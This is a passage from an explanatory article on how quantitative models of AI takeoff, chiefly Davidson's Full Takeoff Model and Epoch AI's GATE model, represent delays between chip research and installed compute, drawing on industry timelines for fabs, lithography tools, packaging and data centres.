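# How quantitative models of AI takeoff represent delays in hardware production

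## From a chip design to running compute: the stages and the quantities models track

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing nearly all of it, or to far surpassing people. Researchers estimate how long that period might last with quantitative models, most of them small systems of equations adapted from the economics of growth. These models center on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Some of that research is on software, where a new idea can go into use within months, and some is on hardware. AI systems could help design better chips, which would give later systems more computing power, but first somebody has to manufacture the chips, install them, supply them with electricity and, in some cases, build a new factory. The hardware lag is the total time between a gain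 in chip research and the use of the extra computing power it makes possible.

Models differ in which stages between chip design and running compute they represent. Chipmakers and their suppliers publish a good deal about how long these stages take, and their figures are the natural ones to compare with the values modellers choose.

### From design to data centre

NVIDIA designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them in factories called fabs. TSMC buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cloud and AI companies run the finished chips in data centres.

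Engineers check a new design in simulation and then hand the final version to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. How long this takes depends heavily on the manufacturing process, or node, which is the full set of steps for making one generation of transistors. Designers can move quickly with a familiar process. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said that for a new process, customers need two to three years of preparation before they have a product, and then one to two years to bring it to high volume. The schedule for TSMC's next process, A14, is consistent with these figures. On its July call, TSMC (2026) reported that customers were already taping out A14 designs, with trial production due in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

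The manufacturer then prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. Direct figures for the time an AI chip spends in the fab are scarce, but two indirect figures suggest roughly three months. TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025) gives an average lead time of 13.2 weeks for non-automotive chips in the second quarter of 2025, though most of those chips are simpler than an AI processor. TSMC reported 80 days of inventory in early 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), but this is weak evidence of time in the fab because inventory includes materials and finished goods as well as unfinished wafers.

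A finished processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two on a common base. More is known about this stage's capacity than about how long it takes. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed competitors who might take on some of the work. New packaging methods also take time to reach production. In April, TSMC was building a pilot line for one and expected production a couple of years later.

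The next stage is the production ramp, when output climbs from first samples to large volumes. NVIDIA's Rubin chip is an example. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process that had been in volume production since late 2022, so the design did not have to wait for a new process. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive told investors that the Rubin chips were already in the fab, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. Customers received the first samples in February 2026, as reported in 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. By June, NVIDIA and its suppliers were ramping production across more than 350 factories in 30 countries. The first quarter of large sales ended on 25 October 2026, about fourteen months after the August announcement. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin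 generates $20 billion*, puts Rubin's revenue in that quarter at $20 billion. That was less than a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

The last stage is installation. A company that puts new chips into a building with power and cooling already in place mostly waits for delivery, which takes around half a year for tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A company that needs a new building waits longer. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets. For very large sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

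Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely cites a national average wait of four years for power, from the property firm JLL, and an industry report that identifies power delivery rather than construction as the bottleneck. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This is probably partly because the biggest buyers started early. Cloud companies told Wei that they had begun working on their power supply five or six years before, and that TSMC's silicon was now holding them back. A four-year queue joined in 2021 would no longer delay a company in 2026, but the same queue would add a lot to the wait of a company that had not foreseen the demand.

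### What existing lines can print, and what needs new tools or a new fab

Rubin's fourteen months are the time for only one kind of improvement, a better chip design that an existing line can print. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes new chip designs from improvements in lithography, the optical printing of circuit patterns. Manufacturers can often start printing a new design without delay, but a lithography improvement has to be built into a machine, and the fab has to fit that machine into its line, before it can be used to make chips.

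These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) estimated its capacity for the standard type at about 65 that year and planned to add 30% for 2027. Building and testing a machine took about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML is reducing that to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Because of the queue, customers wait more than a year from order to delivery, and nearly all of 2027's output is already sold. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months and that upgrading a fab takes about two years in total, including installation and the time needed to reach good yields.

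Upgrading existing equipment can add some capacity faster than that. ASML also upgrades machines that customers already own (ASML, 2026). TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research describes a refit of one older TSMC fab that should add 25,000 wafers a month within a year, using its existing workforce and clean rooms.

Adding capacity is slow when it requires a new fab. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about new competitors, and a dominant manufacturer has some interest in making entry look slow, but TSMC's own schedules support his estimate. The company had finished building its second Arizona fab by January 2026, planned to install the tools that year, and expected high-volume production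 only in the second half of 2027. Wei expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 to add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027; the money was for supply in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and other work before construction.

Developing a new process and building the capacity to use it takes the longest. For its A14 process, TSMC puts the time from the start of development to the end of the ramp at five to seven years. A14 improves moderately on the 2-nanometre process, with 10 to 15% more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and close to 20% more density.

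| Stage | Time | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a product for a new process | 2–3 years (TSMC) | The manufacturer is still developing the process |
| Lead time for chips in general | About 3 months (TechInsights) | Data-centre construction |
| New AI chip on an existing process, from fab to large sales | About 14 months (Rubin) | Customers test samples and prepare sites |
| EUV machine, order to delivery | 12–18 months (Epoch AI) | Construction of the fab that will house it |
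| Refit or upgrade of a fab | 1 year (Global Semi Research) to 2 years (Epoch AI) | Production on the fab's other lines |
| New fab | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 to ramp (TSMC) | Process development, chip design |
| New process, development to high volume | 5–7 years (TSMC) | Improved designs on older processes |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 1–3.6 years (Epoch AI) | Chip production, the queue for power |
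| Grid power, US average | 4 years (Lovely) | Everything above |

Most of the stages overlap, so the sum of the middle column, well over a decade, is far too long an estimate of the hardware lag. Customers tape out designs while TSMC is still finishing the process, and developers open large data centres one building at a time. Only the physical steps have to happen in strict order: the wafer leaves the fab, the chip is packaged, and then it is plugged in.

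The overlap depends on foresight, though. TSMC now plans capacity with its customers at least two to three years ahead. An unexpectedly improved chip design could still use the fabs, buildings and power that companies had ordered for earlier chips, provided existing production lines could print it. If it needed new lithography machines, the manufacturer would have to wait for ASML to fill earlier orders.

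These durations can change. In response to demand, ASML is working to cut its build time by about a third, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days when one to two years was normal. But Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of lead time, because the company moves from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centres, and finally to paying for fabs. A model that uses a single number for the hardware lag therefore averages over very different ways of getting compute, and the right average depends on the size of the expansion being modelled.

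### The quantities that models track

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to pass between two stated levels of capability or impact. It is usually given in years, so a larger figure means a slower takeoff. Any estimate has to name the two levels because authors choose different ones. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson contrasts this with the older definition in the book *Superintelligence*, where takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Figures based on these two definitions are not directly comparable.

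Computing work is counted in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms let developers train the same system with a tenth of the operations, then each operation counts for ten of the old ones. For the largest training run of a given moment, Davidson breaks the quantity into three factors:

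effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. FLOP per dollar, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys, is the usual measure of chip quality and the factor that chip research directly affects.

At any given time, FLOP per dollar has several values: the one that the best finished research would allow, the one for the best chips on sale, and the average across all chips in use. In autumn 2026, research on A14 was well advanced, Rubin was on sale, and most of the world's AI was running on older chips. The hardware lag separates these values, and a model with no lag uses a single value for all three.

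Next comes the link from research effort to progress. Annual research input is the effort that goes into chip research in one year, measured in money or in labour. Cumulative research input is all the effort so far. The distinction matters because most takeoff models tie the level of technology to the cumulative figure. Write Q for cumulative research input and A for FLOP per dollar, with Q₀ and A₀ for their values today. The law is

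A = A₀ × (Q / Q₀)^r

Each doubling of cumulative research input yields r doublings of output. If the total of all past research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles when r = 1, quadruples when r = 2, and rises by about 41% when r = 0.5. In these models, which economists call semi-endogenous, progress comes from research effort, but the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as the technology advances.

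In this formula, the growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of Q, and Q grows each year by the fraction R / Q, where R is annual research input. If R stays constant while Q grows, the fraction shrinks and progress slows. Steady exponential improvement therefore requires research input to keep growing.

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing doublings of output with doublings of input over the same years. For chips, Forethought reports about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of hardware research input. Its central estimate for AI software is much lower, at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought gives two good reasons not to assume that r for chips will stay at five. The historical input includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so extra thinking alone, which is what AI would supply first, should achieve less. Returns should also fall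 as chips approach physical limits.

The value of r also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down when output feeds back into input. Suppose AI does all the research and its annual effort rises in proportion to A. After Q has doubled once, the next doubling needs twice as much research, but the annual effort is now 2^r times as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. Successive doublings take equal time if r = 1, less time if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. This is why writers on takeoff treat r = 1 as the threshold for accelerating progress. The calculation assumes that better technology is put to use immediately, which is not true of chips.

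Yearly production is the computing power that manufacturers add in a year, while installed compute is the stock in use, which runs AI research and AI services. Suppose an operator with flat spending replaces a quarter of its fleet each year. If new chips suddenly provide twice the computing power for the same money, the operator has 25% more computing power after one year and needs four years to reach double. A fast-growing fleet responds sooner because more of it is new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute stock, worth more than $15 billion in 2025, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, ignoring retirements, chips less than a year old make up about 55% of the stock at the end of any year. Doubling the computing power of those chips would therefore raise the year-end total by about 55%, compared with 25% for the flat fleet.

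### The research-jump test

A thought experiment can help compare ways of representing the lag. Suppose AI multiplies the annual input to chip research by ten overnight and holds it there, while spending on chips, fabs and data centres stays what it would have been anyway. Because spending doesn't change, the test isolates how a gain in research becomes computing power and leaves out how much more investors would pay for chips if AI improved. It also leaves out any further feedback from better chips to more research, since research input stays at ten times its old level.

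To see what the research law alone implies, suppose cumulative input before the jump equals ten years of work at the old annual rate. Each year after the jump then adds as much input as the field had accumulated before it.

| Years after the jump | Cumulative input, in years of work at the old rate | FLOP per dollar if r = 1 | FLOP per dollar if r = 5 | FLOP per dollar if r = 5, without the jump |
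|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 243 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 1,024 | 3.7 |

The jump multiplies the rate of progress by ten, but the level is unchanged at first because Q has not had time to grow. The column for r = 5 should not be read as a forecast, because Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and at r = 5 the law would reach that limit in about eighteen months.

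These values all describe research, but without a hardware lag they would also describe the chips on sale. In practice, a design finished in the first year that suited existing production lines might reach large sales a little over a year after tape-out, if Rubin is a guide. A gain that depended on a new manufacturing process would not arrive for several years. The test therefore compares representations of the lag by when the first better chips go on sale and how installed compute changes from then on.

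## A fixed delay and slowly growing stocks: the Full Takeoff Model

The simplest way to represent the hardware lag is a fixed delay, a set number of years before a research result has any effect. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, uses a one-year delay in its best-guess version. Hardware can still take much longer than that to respond in the model, because one year's work adds little to decades of past research, new chips start out as a small part of the installed stock, and chip factories take years to build. Davidson designed the model and Epoch AI coded it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a web version that lets readers enter their own parameter values and see how the results change.

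### How AI enters chip research

At each time step, the model uses three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to Epoch AI's mathematical overview, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, all three take capital, human labour and effective compute as inputs. Their output determines how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with. The human workforce and the economy's general productivity change over time independently of the rest of the model.

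Each function divides its work into tasks. AI takes over a task once developers have trained a system with enough effective compute to do it and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run of 10^32 FLOP would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one of 10^36 FLOP would produce AI that can do all of them. He sets the thresholds for hardware and software research slightly lower, so AI speeds up its own development before it transforms the rest of the economy.

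The first part of his full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, has a simplified formula for the annual research input R that goes into chips:

R = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

Here K is physical equipment, L is the human workforce, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. When f is zero, R depends only on L and K. As f rises, weight shifts from L to C, and at f = 1 AI has replaced the human researchers. The weight on equipment stays at 0.3 because chip research needs experiments on materials and new designs as well as thought. At full automation, with the same equipment, AI labour would have to grow about 27-fold to raise R tenfold.

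The simulation uses a stricter formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, which limits how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI labour working with a fixed amount of equipment would speed up hardware research by a factor of about a hundred at most.

Human spending also raises R. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, real spending on chip research grows by about 17% a year, up from 4 or 5%. He based this figure on fields that had expanded quickly, such as American defence research, which grew by 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and ASML's research spending, which grew by 17% a year between 2016 and 2021. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI becomes the larger source of growth in R when it does about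 a quarter of the cognitive tasks. With effective compute growing at 100% a year, AI then adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100%, or 17.5%, to R's annual growth.

Davidson's texts give different ceilings for annual spending on hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets the ceiling at 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year, while Davidson's June 2023 summary sets it at 1%. The 3% figure is probably older, because the report describes the largest training run as of July 2022 and still contains notes on unfinished work. Neither ceiling would make much difference to a takeoff of a few years, because spending that starts at $70 billion a year and grows by 17% annually would take about fifteen years to reach 1% of world output and about twenty to reach 3%.

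### What a doubling of research buys

Better chips come from cumulative research input, Q, through the law in which each doubling of Q yields r doublings of FLOP per dollar, A. Davidson derives it from a standard growth equation:

dA/dt = δ × R × A^φ

The pace of improvement depends on this year's research and the current level of A. δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time makes A proportional to Q^(1/(1 − φ)), so r equals 1/(1 − φ).

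To estimate r, he divided the historical growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, after adjusting the spending for inflation. The answer depends on the period and on the kind of chip:

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
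| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He took 5.2 as his central estimate because most AI runs on graphics processors. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar requires about 14% more research than the one before. The model also lowers r by the same amount for every tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar, until r reaches zero at the physical limit.

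The estimate covers all semiconductor research, from new transistors to chip layouts. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that a narrower category, the design of chips specialised for AI, would be a better fit in the near term, while designers can still get more out of existing manufacturing processes. Over longer periods, progress would depend on new kinds of computing, which would require a wider range of research than the model includes. Davidson concludes that the model may underestimate hardware progress early on and overestimate it later.

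Davidson could infer very little about the hardware delay from these data and had to get its length from another source. If research input grows steadily and chips reach the market three years after the research behind them, FLOP per dollar grows at the same rate as it would with no delay, but reaches each level three years later. An estimate of r from growth rates is therefore about the same for any constant delay.

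### The hardware adoption delay

Davidson's hardware adoption delay is the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. His best guess is one year. The aggressive value, which makes takeoff faster, is zero, because existing production lines can print some improved designs almost at once. The conservative value is 2.5 years, his estimate of how long it takes to build a new fab for designs that need one.

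The one-year delay is an average over improvements that need a new fab and those that do not. Davidson gave no weights, but if improvements that needed a new fab waited 2.5 years and the rest did not wait, a one-year average would mean that 40% needed a new fab.

Davidson's best guess seems somewhat short compared with industry timelines. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which used a process already in production, took about fourteen months to go from the fab to large-scale sales. The comparison is inexact because Davidson's delay ends at commercial release, and Rubin's customers had samples after about six months. His 2.5 years fits TSMC's figure of two to three years to build a fab, but TSMC then needs another one to two years to bring the fab to full output.

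The delay enters the model at a single point, where a year's chip purchases join the installed stock. Write H for installed compute, S for the year's worldwide spending on chips, and d for the delay in years. The stock equation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, with the delay included, then becomes:

H(t + 1) = H(t) + S(t) × A(t − d)

With d = 1, this year's money buys chips as good as last year's research allowed, rather than this year's. Research keeps adding to Q during the wait, so the delay makes each new design arrive d years late but doesn't reduce the rate at which designs arrive. The model has no such delay for software, because developers can put a better algorithm onto every existing chip at once.

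Once the delay has passed, the equation applies the better FLOP per dollar to that year's entire chip budget. The model therefore leaves out the gradual production ramp of real launches, such as Rubin's, unless the user lengthens the delay to allow for it.

### The inertia of past research

The research law itself causes a longer delay. The growth rate of cumulative research input is this year's input divided by the total so far. If annual input has grown at 5% a year for a long time, the total also grows at 5%. If annual input then starts growing at 17%, the next year's input is only slightly larger than it would have been, and the total so far is the same, so the total's growth rate hardly changes at first.

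The table follows a field that has done 105 units of research so far, 5 of them in the latest year.

| Year | Annual input | Cumulative input | Growth of cumulative input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 105 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 111 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 118 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 135 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 12.8 | 159 | 8.8% |
| 8 | 17.6 | 191 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 24.0 | 236 | 11.3% |
| 20 | 115.5 | 866 | 15.4% |

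The total does not grow faster than 10% a year until the eighth year, the figure Davidson gives, and by then annual input has more than tripled. At r = 5.2, FLOP per dollar doubles about every 2.7 years at the start, every 1.4 years in year eight, and every nine or ten months once the total is growing as fast as annual input.

Over a short takeoff, the slow growth of these stocks matters far more than a one-year delay. Three years of the faster spending growth leave cumulative input about 3% higher than otherwise, and FLOP per dollar about 19% higher. The median takeoff in Davidson's simulations, from 20% to 100% automation, also lasts about three years. Spending starts growing faster before that, at wake-up (6% automation), but there is still little time for human spending to improve chips before such a takeoff ends.

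Davidson himself thought the forecast was a little slow, because research budgets might more than double in one quick step and grow from there. A doubling would immediately raise the total's growth from 5% to 10%, whereas faster spending growth would take eight years to do the same. But he was unsure the field could use so much money well so soon, because training chip researchers takes years. Copies of an AI researcher need no such training, so a sudden jump in research input is easier to imagine from AI than from money.

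### The installed stock and the supply of chips

After a better chip goes on sale, it takes time to become a large part of the computing power in use, though less time the better it is. To estimate the world's computing capacity, Davidson assumed that the installed stock equals two years of production. If the number of chips made each year stays the same and nobody retires old ones, a new chip with twice the computing power needs a year of production to supply half of all installed compute. A chip eight times as powerful needs three months, and one that is only 25% better needs nineteen months. The installed stock therefore slows ordinary progress substantially, but its effect is fairly weak when progress is very rapid.

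The *Takeoff speeds report* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If yearly production of computing power grows at a constant rate, the installed stock grows at the same rate, so the distinction between production and stock matters only when growth speeds up. Davidson included this distinction in the simulation and found that it made takeoff slightly slower.

Even this may overstate how much the stock of existing chips slows AI. The model's stock includes all the world's chips and doesn't separate those that run AI from those in phones or laptops, which Davidson regards as a weakness. The stock of AI chips is younger and grows faster, so new designs should spread through it sooner.

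The number of chips made each year has its own slow growth rate. Davidson expects worldwide spending on chips to grow by about 22% a year after wake-up, doubling roughly every three years. He treats spending here as the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar as the computing power of each chip, so higher chip prices do not count as growth.

Davidson based the 22% on three comparisons that he considered only weakly relevant. TSMC's recent revenue growth suggested 15 to 30% a year, and munitions production in the Second World War suggested 20 to 30%. The third comparison was the time it takes to build a fab, which published estimates put at two to five years. If the number of fabs could double in that time, it would grow by 14 to 35% a year, but he thought this assumption was aggressive and lowered the range to 10 to 25%. The average of the three midpoints is 22%.

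Fab construction thus affects the model twice, through the hardware adoption delay and through the growth of chip output. The two effects are distinct when a company builds a fab to make more of an existing chip, but they overlap when it builds one for a new process, because the same fab then provides both better chips and more of them. Davidson acknowledges that this overlap makes his sharp division between chip research and chip manufacture not entirely realistic.

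In the model, AI speeds up fab construction only a little, and only by making the whole economy grow faster. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 5%, growth in chip spending rises from 22% to 24%. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls this conservative, since companies short of computing power would probably direct a lot of AI labour at making more chips. On Davidson's simplified formula, AI has to do about 45% of cognitive tasks before it adds as much to the growth of chip output as human investment does. The equivalent threshold for chip research is about 25%.

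A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run without new chips by using a larger share of existing ones. Davidson assumes this share grows about threefold a year after wake-up until it reaches a cap. He expected that in 2030 the share would still have room to grow ten- to hundredfold. Until it reaches the cap, training runs can grow quickly however long the hardware lag is.

### The research-jump test

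The earlier illustration of the research-jump test, in which AI raises annual chip research input tenfold overnight, assumed that past research amounted to ten years of input at the pre-jump rate. In Davidson's model, annual growth of 5% implies about twenty years' worth, so the same jump adds proportionally less to the total. Even so, a tenfold jump raises annual input from 5% of the total to 50%. After a year, cumulative input is 1.5 times its starting level, and FLOP per dollar at the research frontier has risen by a factor of 1.5^5.2, or about eight. Without the jump, it would have risen by about 29%.

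The next table adds the delay. It excludes ordinary improvements already on their way to market when the jump occurs. For installed compute, it assumes constant chip output, no retirements and a starting stock equal to two years of production.

| Years after the jump | Cumulative input | FLOP per dollar on sale, no delay | On sale, 1-year delay | On sale, 2.5-year delay | Installed compute, 1-year delay |
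|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 37 | 8.2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 117 | 37 | 3.2 | 13 |

Past research dampens the effect of a sudden jump in research input very little, because the new annual input is large compared with all previous input combined. The delay still applies in full. Chips that a buyer could otherwise have had after one year arrive after two years if the delay is one year, or after three and a half if it is two and a half, but they are just as good. Installed compute lags further behind. With a one-year delay, it is about three times its starting level after two years, when the chips on sale are eight times as good as at the start.

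These gains are too large because the table ignores physical limits and duplicated effort. Physical limits matter less in the first year than later. Davidson reports that they hardly affect his results if they lie at or above 10^25 FLOP per dollar. At his rental price of $1 an hour, an NVIDIA A100 chip provides about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, roughly seven and a half orders of magnitude below that level. If r falls evenly to zero over those orders of magnitude, the first-year gain drops from about 8-fold to 7-fold, and the three-year gain from 117-fold to about 64-fold. A limit only a hundred times above today's chips, which is roughly Forethought's estimate for the current paradigm, would cut the gains to about 5-fold and 20-fold.

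Duplicated effort further reduces the early gain. When many researchers work on a problem at once, some repeat each other's work, so ten times the input produces less than ten times the progress in a year. The model represents this by raising annual input to a power λ below 1. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two-thirds, which means a tenfold jump in annual input has the effect of only about a 4.6-fold increase.

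If past effort was partly duplicated, useful input grew more slowly than spending, so the historical record implies a higher r, of about 7.8. Useful annual input is also only 3.3% of the accumulated total, compared with 5% in the simpler calculation. The jump therefore raises the total by about 15% in the first year, and FLOP per dollar roughly triples. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that λ doesn't affect the forecast while research input grows steadily, because the higher r cancels it out, but that it lengthens the lag when growth speeds up. The penalty applies to extra researchers working in parallel, and would be smaller if the jump came from the same number of AI researchers thinking faster.

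The single delay is an approximation too. Suppose that 60% of the progress, measured in doublings, comes from designs that existing production lines can make immediately, and that the other 40% has to wait 2.5 years for a new fab. The average wait is still one year. But one year after the jump, the chips on sale would already be about 3.5 times as good, while the model with a single delay shows no gain. The two versions are nearly level after two years. After three, the mixed version shows a 28-fold gain and the single-delay version a 37-fold gain. Using an average delay therefore leaves out an early gain that might matter a good deal in a short takeoff, and makes the later gains come too soon.

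### Delays the model leaves out

A reader of the report asked Davidson about steps the parameter seemed to miss, such as the time needed after a chip's commercial release to produce hundreds of thousands of copies and build a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied that there was no additional parameter for this, but that after the delay it would still take months or years to make enough of the new chips to form a significant part of the world's computing power.

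Davidson's answer covers chip production but not data centre construction. In the stock equation, a chip adds to installed compute as soon as somebody buys it, whether or not it has a building and a power supply. That is reasonable for a company replacing old chips in an existing data centre. But if a company needs a new site and didn't order it well in advance, the model leaves out a wait of one to several years. The reader also asked whether extra delays would make software more important to takeoff relative to hardware, and Davidson agreed that they would.

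The other missing step was further up the supply chain. The reader suggested that if chip research produced large gains quickly, chipmakers might need so many new machines that the toolmakers would have to build new factories before anyone could equip a new fab. Davidson agreed that the delay could then be significantly longer than his estimate. ASML's nearly full order book for 2027 shows how this might happen. A user of the model can enter a longer delay, but it then applies throughout the run, to a small improvement in chip design as well as to a surge that would exceed the toolmakers' capacity.

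## Rising costs of fast expansion: the GATE model

Economists often represent the difficulty of expanding production quickly with an adjustment cost, an extra cost that rises the faster a stock grows. Epoch AI used one for computing hardware in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which it released in March 2025. The model, described in *GATE* (2025), has no parameter for a delay between research and better chips, or between paying for chips and using them. A buyer can expand the chip stock at any speed, but faster expansion costs more. With the default settings, doubling the stock in one year costs about ten times the base price of the chips, while doubling it over three years costs about twice the base price.

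### A planner for the world economy

In GATE, a single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, controls the whole world economy and tries to maximise the lifetime well-being of an average household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. It also divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Epoch AI's program starts with a guess at the best plan and improves it step by step. It typically simulates 160 years and reports the first 80.

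Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI does about 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. The share begins to rise at around 10^30.5 FLOP of effective training compute and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. The compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" perform the automated tasks. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that still need people limit total output. Automation still raises output, and the planner can invest part of the gain in more chips and research, which leads to more automation.

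In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets the growth of chip spending himself. GATE's planner chooses how much to spend, and without the adjustment cost it would buy its ideal stock of chips at once.

In GATE, AI affects chip supply only through money. The model measures research input as total spending and doesn't separate human researchers from AI ones, a simplification that Epoch AI chose deliberately. AI makes the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on chips, but it has no specific role in building fabs.

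### Installed compute and the cost of adding to it

The paper uses different letters from Davidson's, but the same symbols as before will do here. H is installed compute, and A is FLOP per dollar, in this case the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. Installed compute changes according to

dH/dt = J × A − δ × H

where J is annual spending on chips at their base price and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Each purchase has the efficiency of the chips on sale at the time, and older chips keep the efficiency they had when new. Hardware research therefore improves only new chips, whereas better software raises the output of the entire stock.

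The equation applies each year's A to that year's purchases, with no equivalent of Davidson's hardware adoption delay. Epoch AI solves the model in one-year steps, so a year's research probably first affects chips bought the following year. This lag is a result of the computation, and Epoch AI reports similar results with other step lengths if they are short enough.

The planner has to spend more than J because of the adjustment cost. Its total spending, I, is

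I = (H / (χ × a × A)) × ((1 + a × J × A / H)^χ − 1)

The fraction J × A / H is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The exponent χ (4 by default) determines how steeply costs rise, and the adjustment timescale a (two years by default) determines how soon they start to matter. The next table shows the formula's results with these values.

| Computing power added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of base price | Cost of the last chip added |
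|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

Ordinary capital is much cheaper to expand. Epoch AI gives it a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2, so doubling the world's buildings and machines in a year would cost only 1.5 times the base price.

Replacements also count as additions. Under the default settings, 30% of the chips wear out each year, so keeping the stock constant means adding 30% a year, at 2.3 times the base price.

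An example in Epoch AI's documentation gives a higher adjustment cost than the formula does. In the example, a buyer spends as much in a year as the existing stock is worth, with a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2. The documentation puts the adjustment costs at around 70% of the money, but under the formula about 27% is lost and 73% becomes chips. With the default values for chips, the loss is about 63%.

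### Research on better chips

FLOP per dollar improves according to

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ) × Λ

where R is annual spending on hardware research. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when spending rises, and φ how much harder it becomes as chips improve. θ is a constant that Epoch AI sets so that growth starts at its present rate. The last factor, Λ, represents physical limits. It starts at one and falls to zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its maximum, five orders of magnitude above the starting level.

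If research spending grows at a steady rate and the limits are far off, FLOP per dollar grows λ/φ times as fast, so this ratio corresponds to r in Davidson's model. Epoch AI adopts his estimate of 5.2, which the online documentation lists directly, but the paper's printed values for the two exponents don't match it. The paper derives φ = 0.0769 from λ = 0.4, then reduces λ to 0.14 without changing φ, which lowers the ratio to 1.8. If research spending grew by 10% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow by about 52% a year with a ratio of 5.2, but only 18% with a ratio of 1.8.

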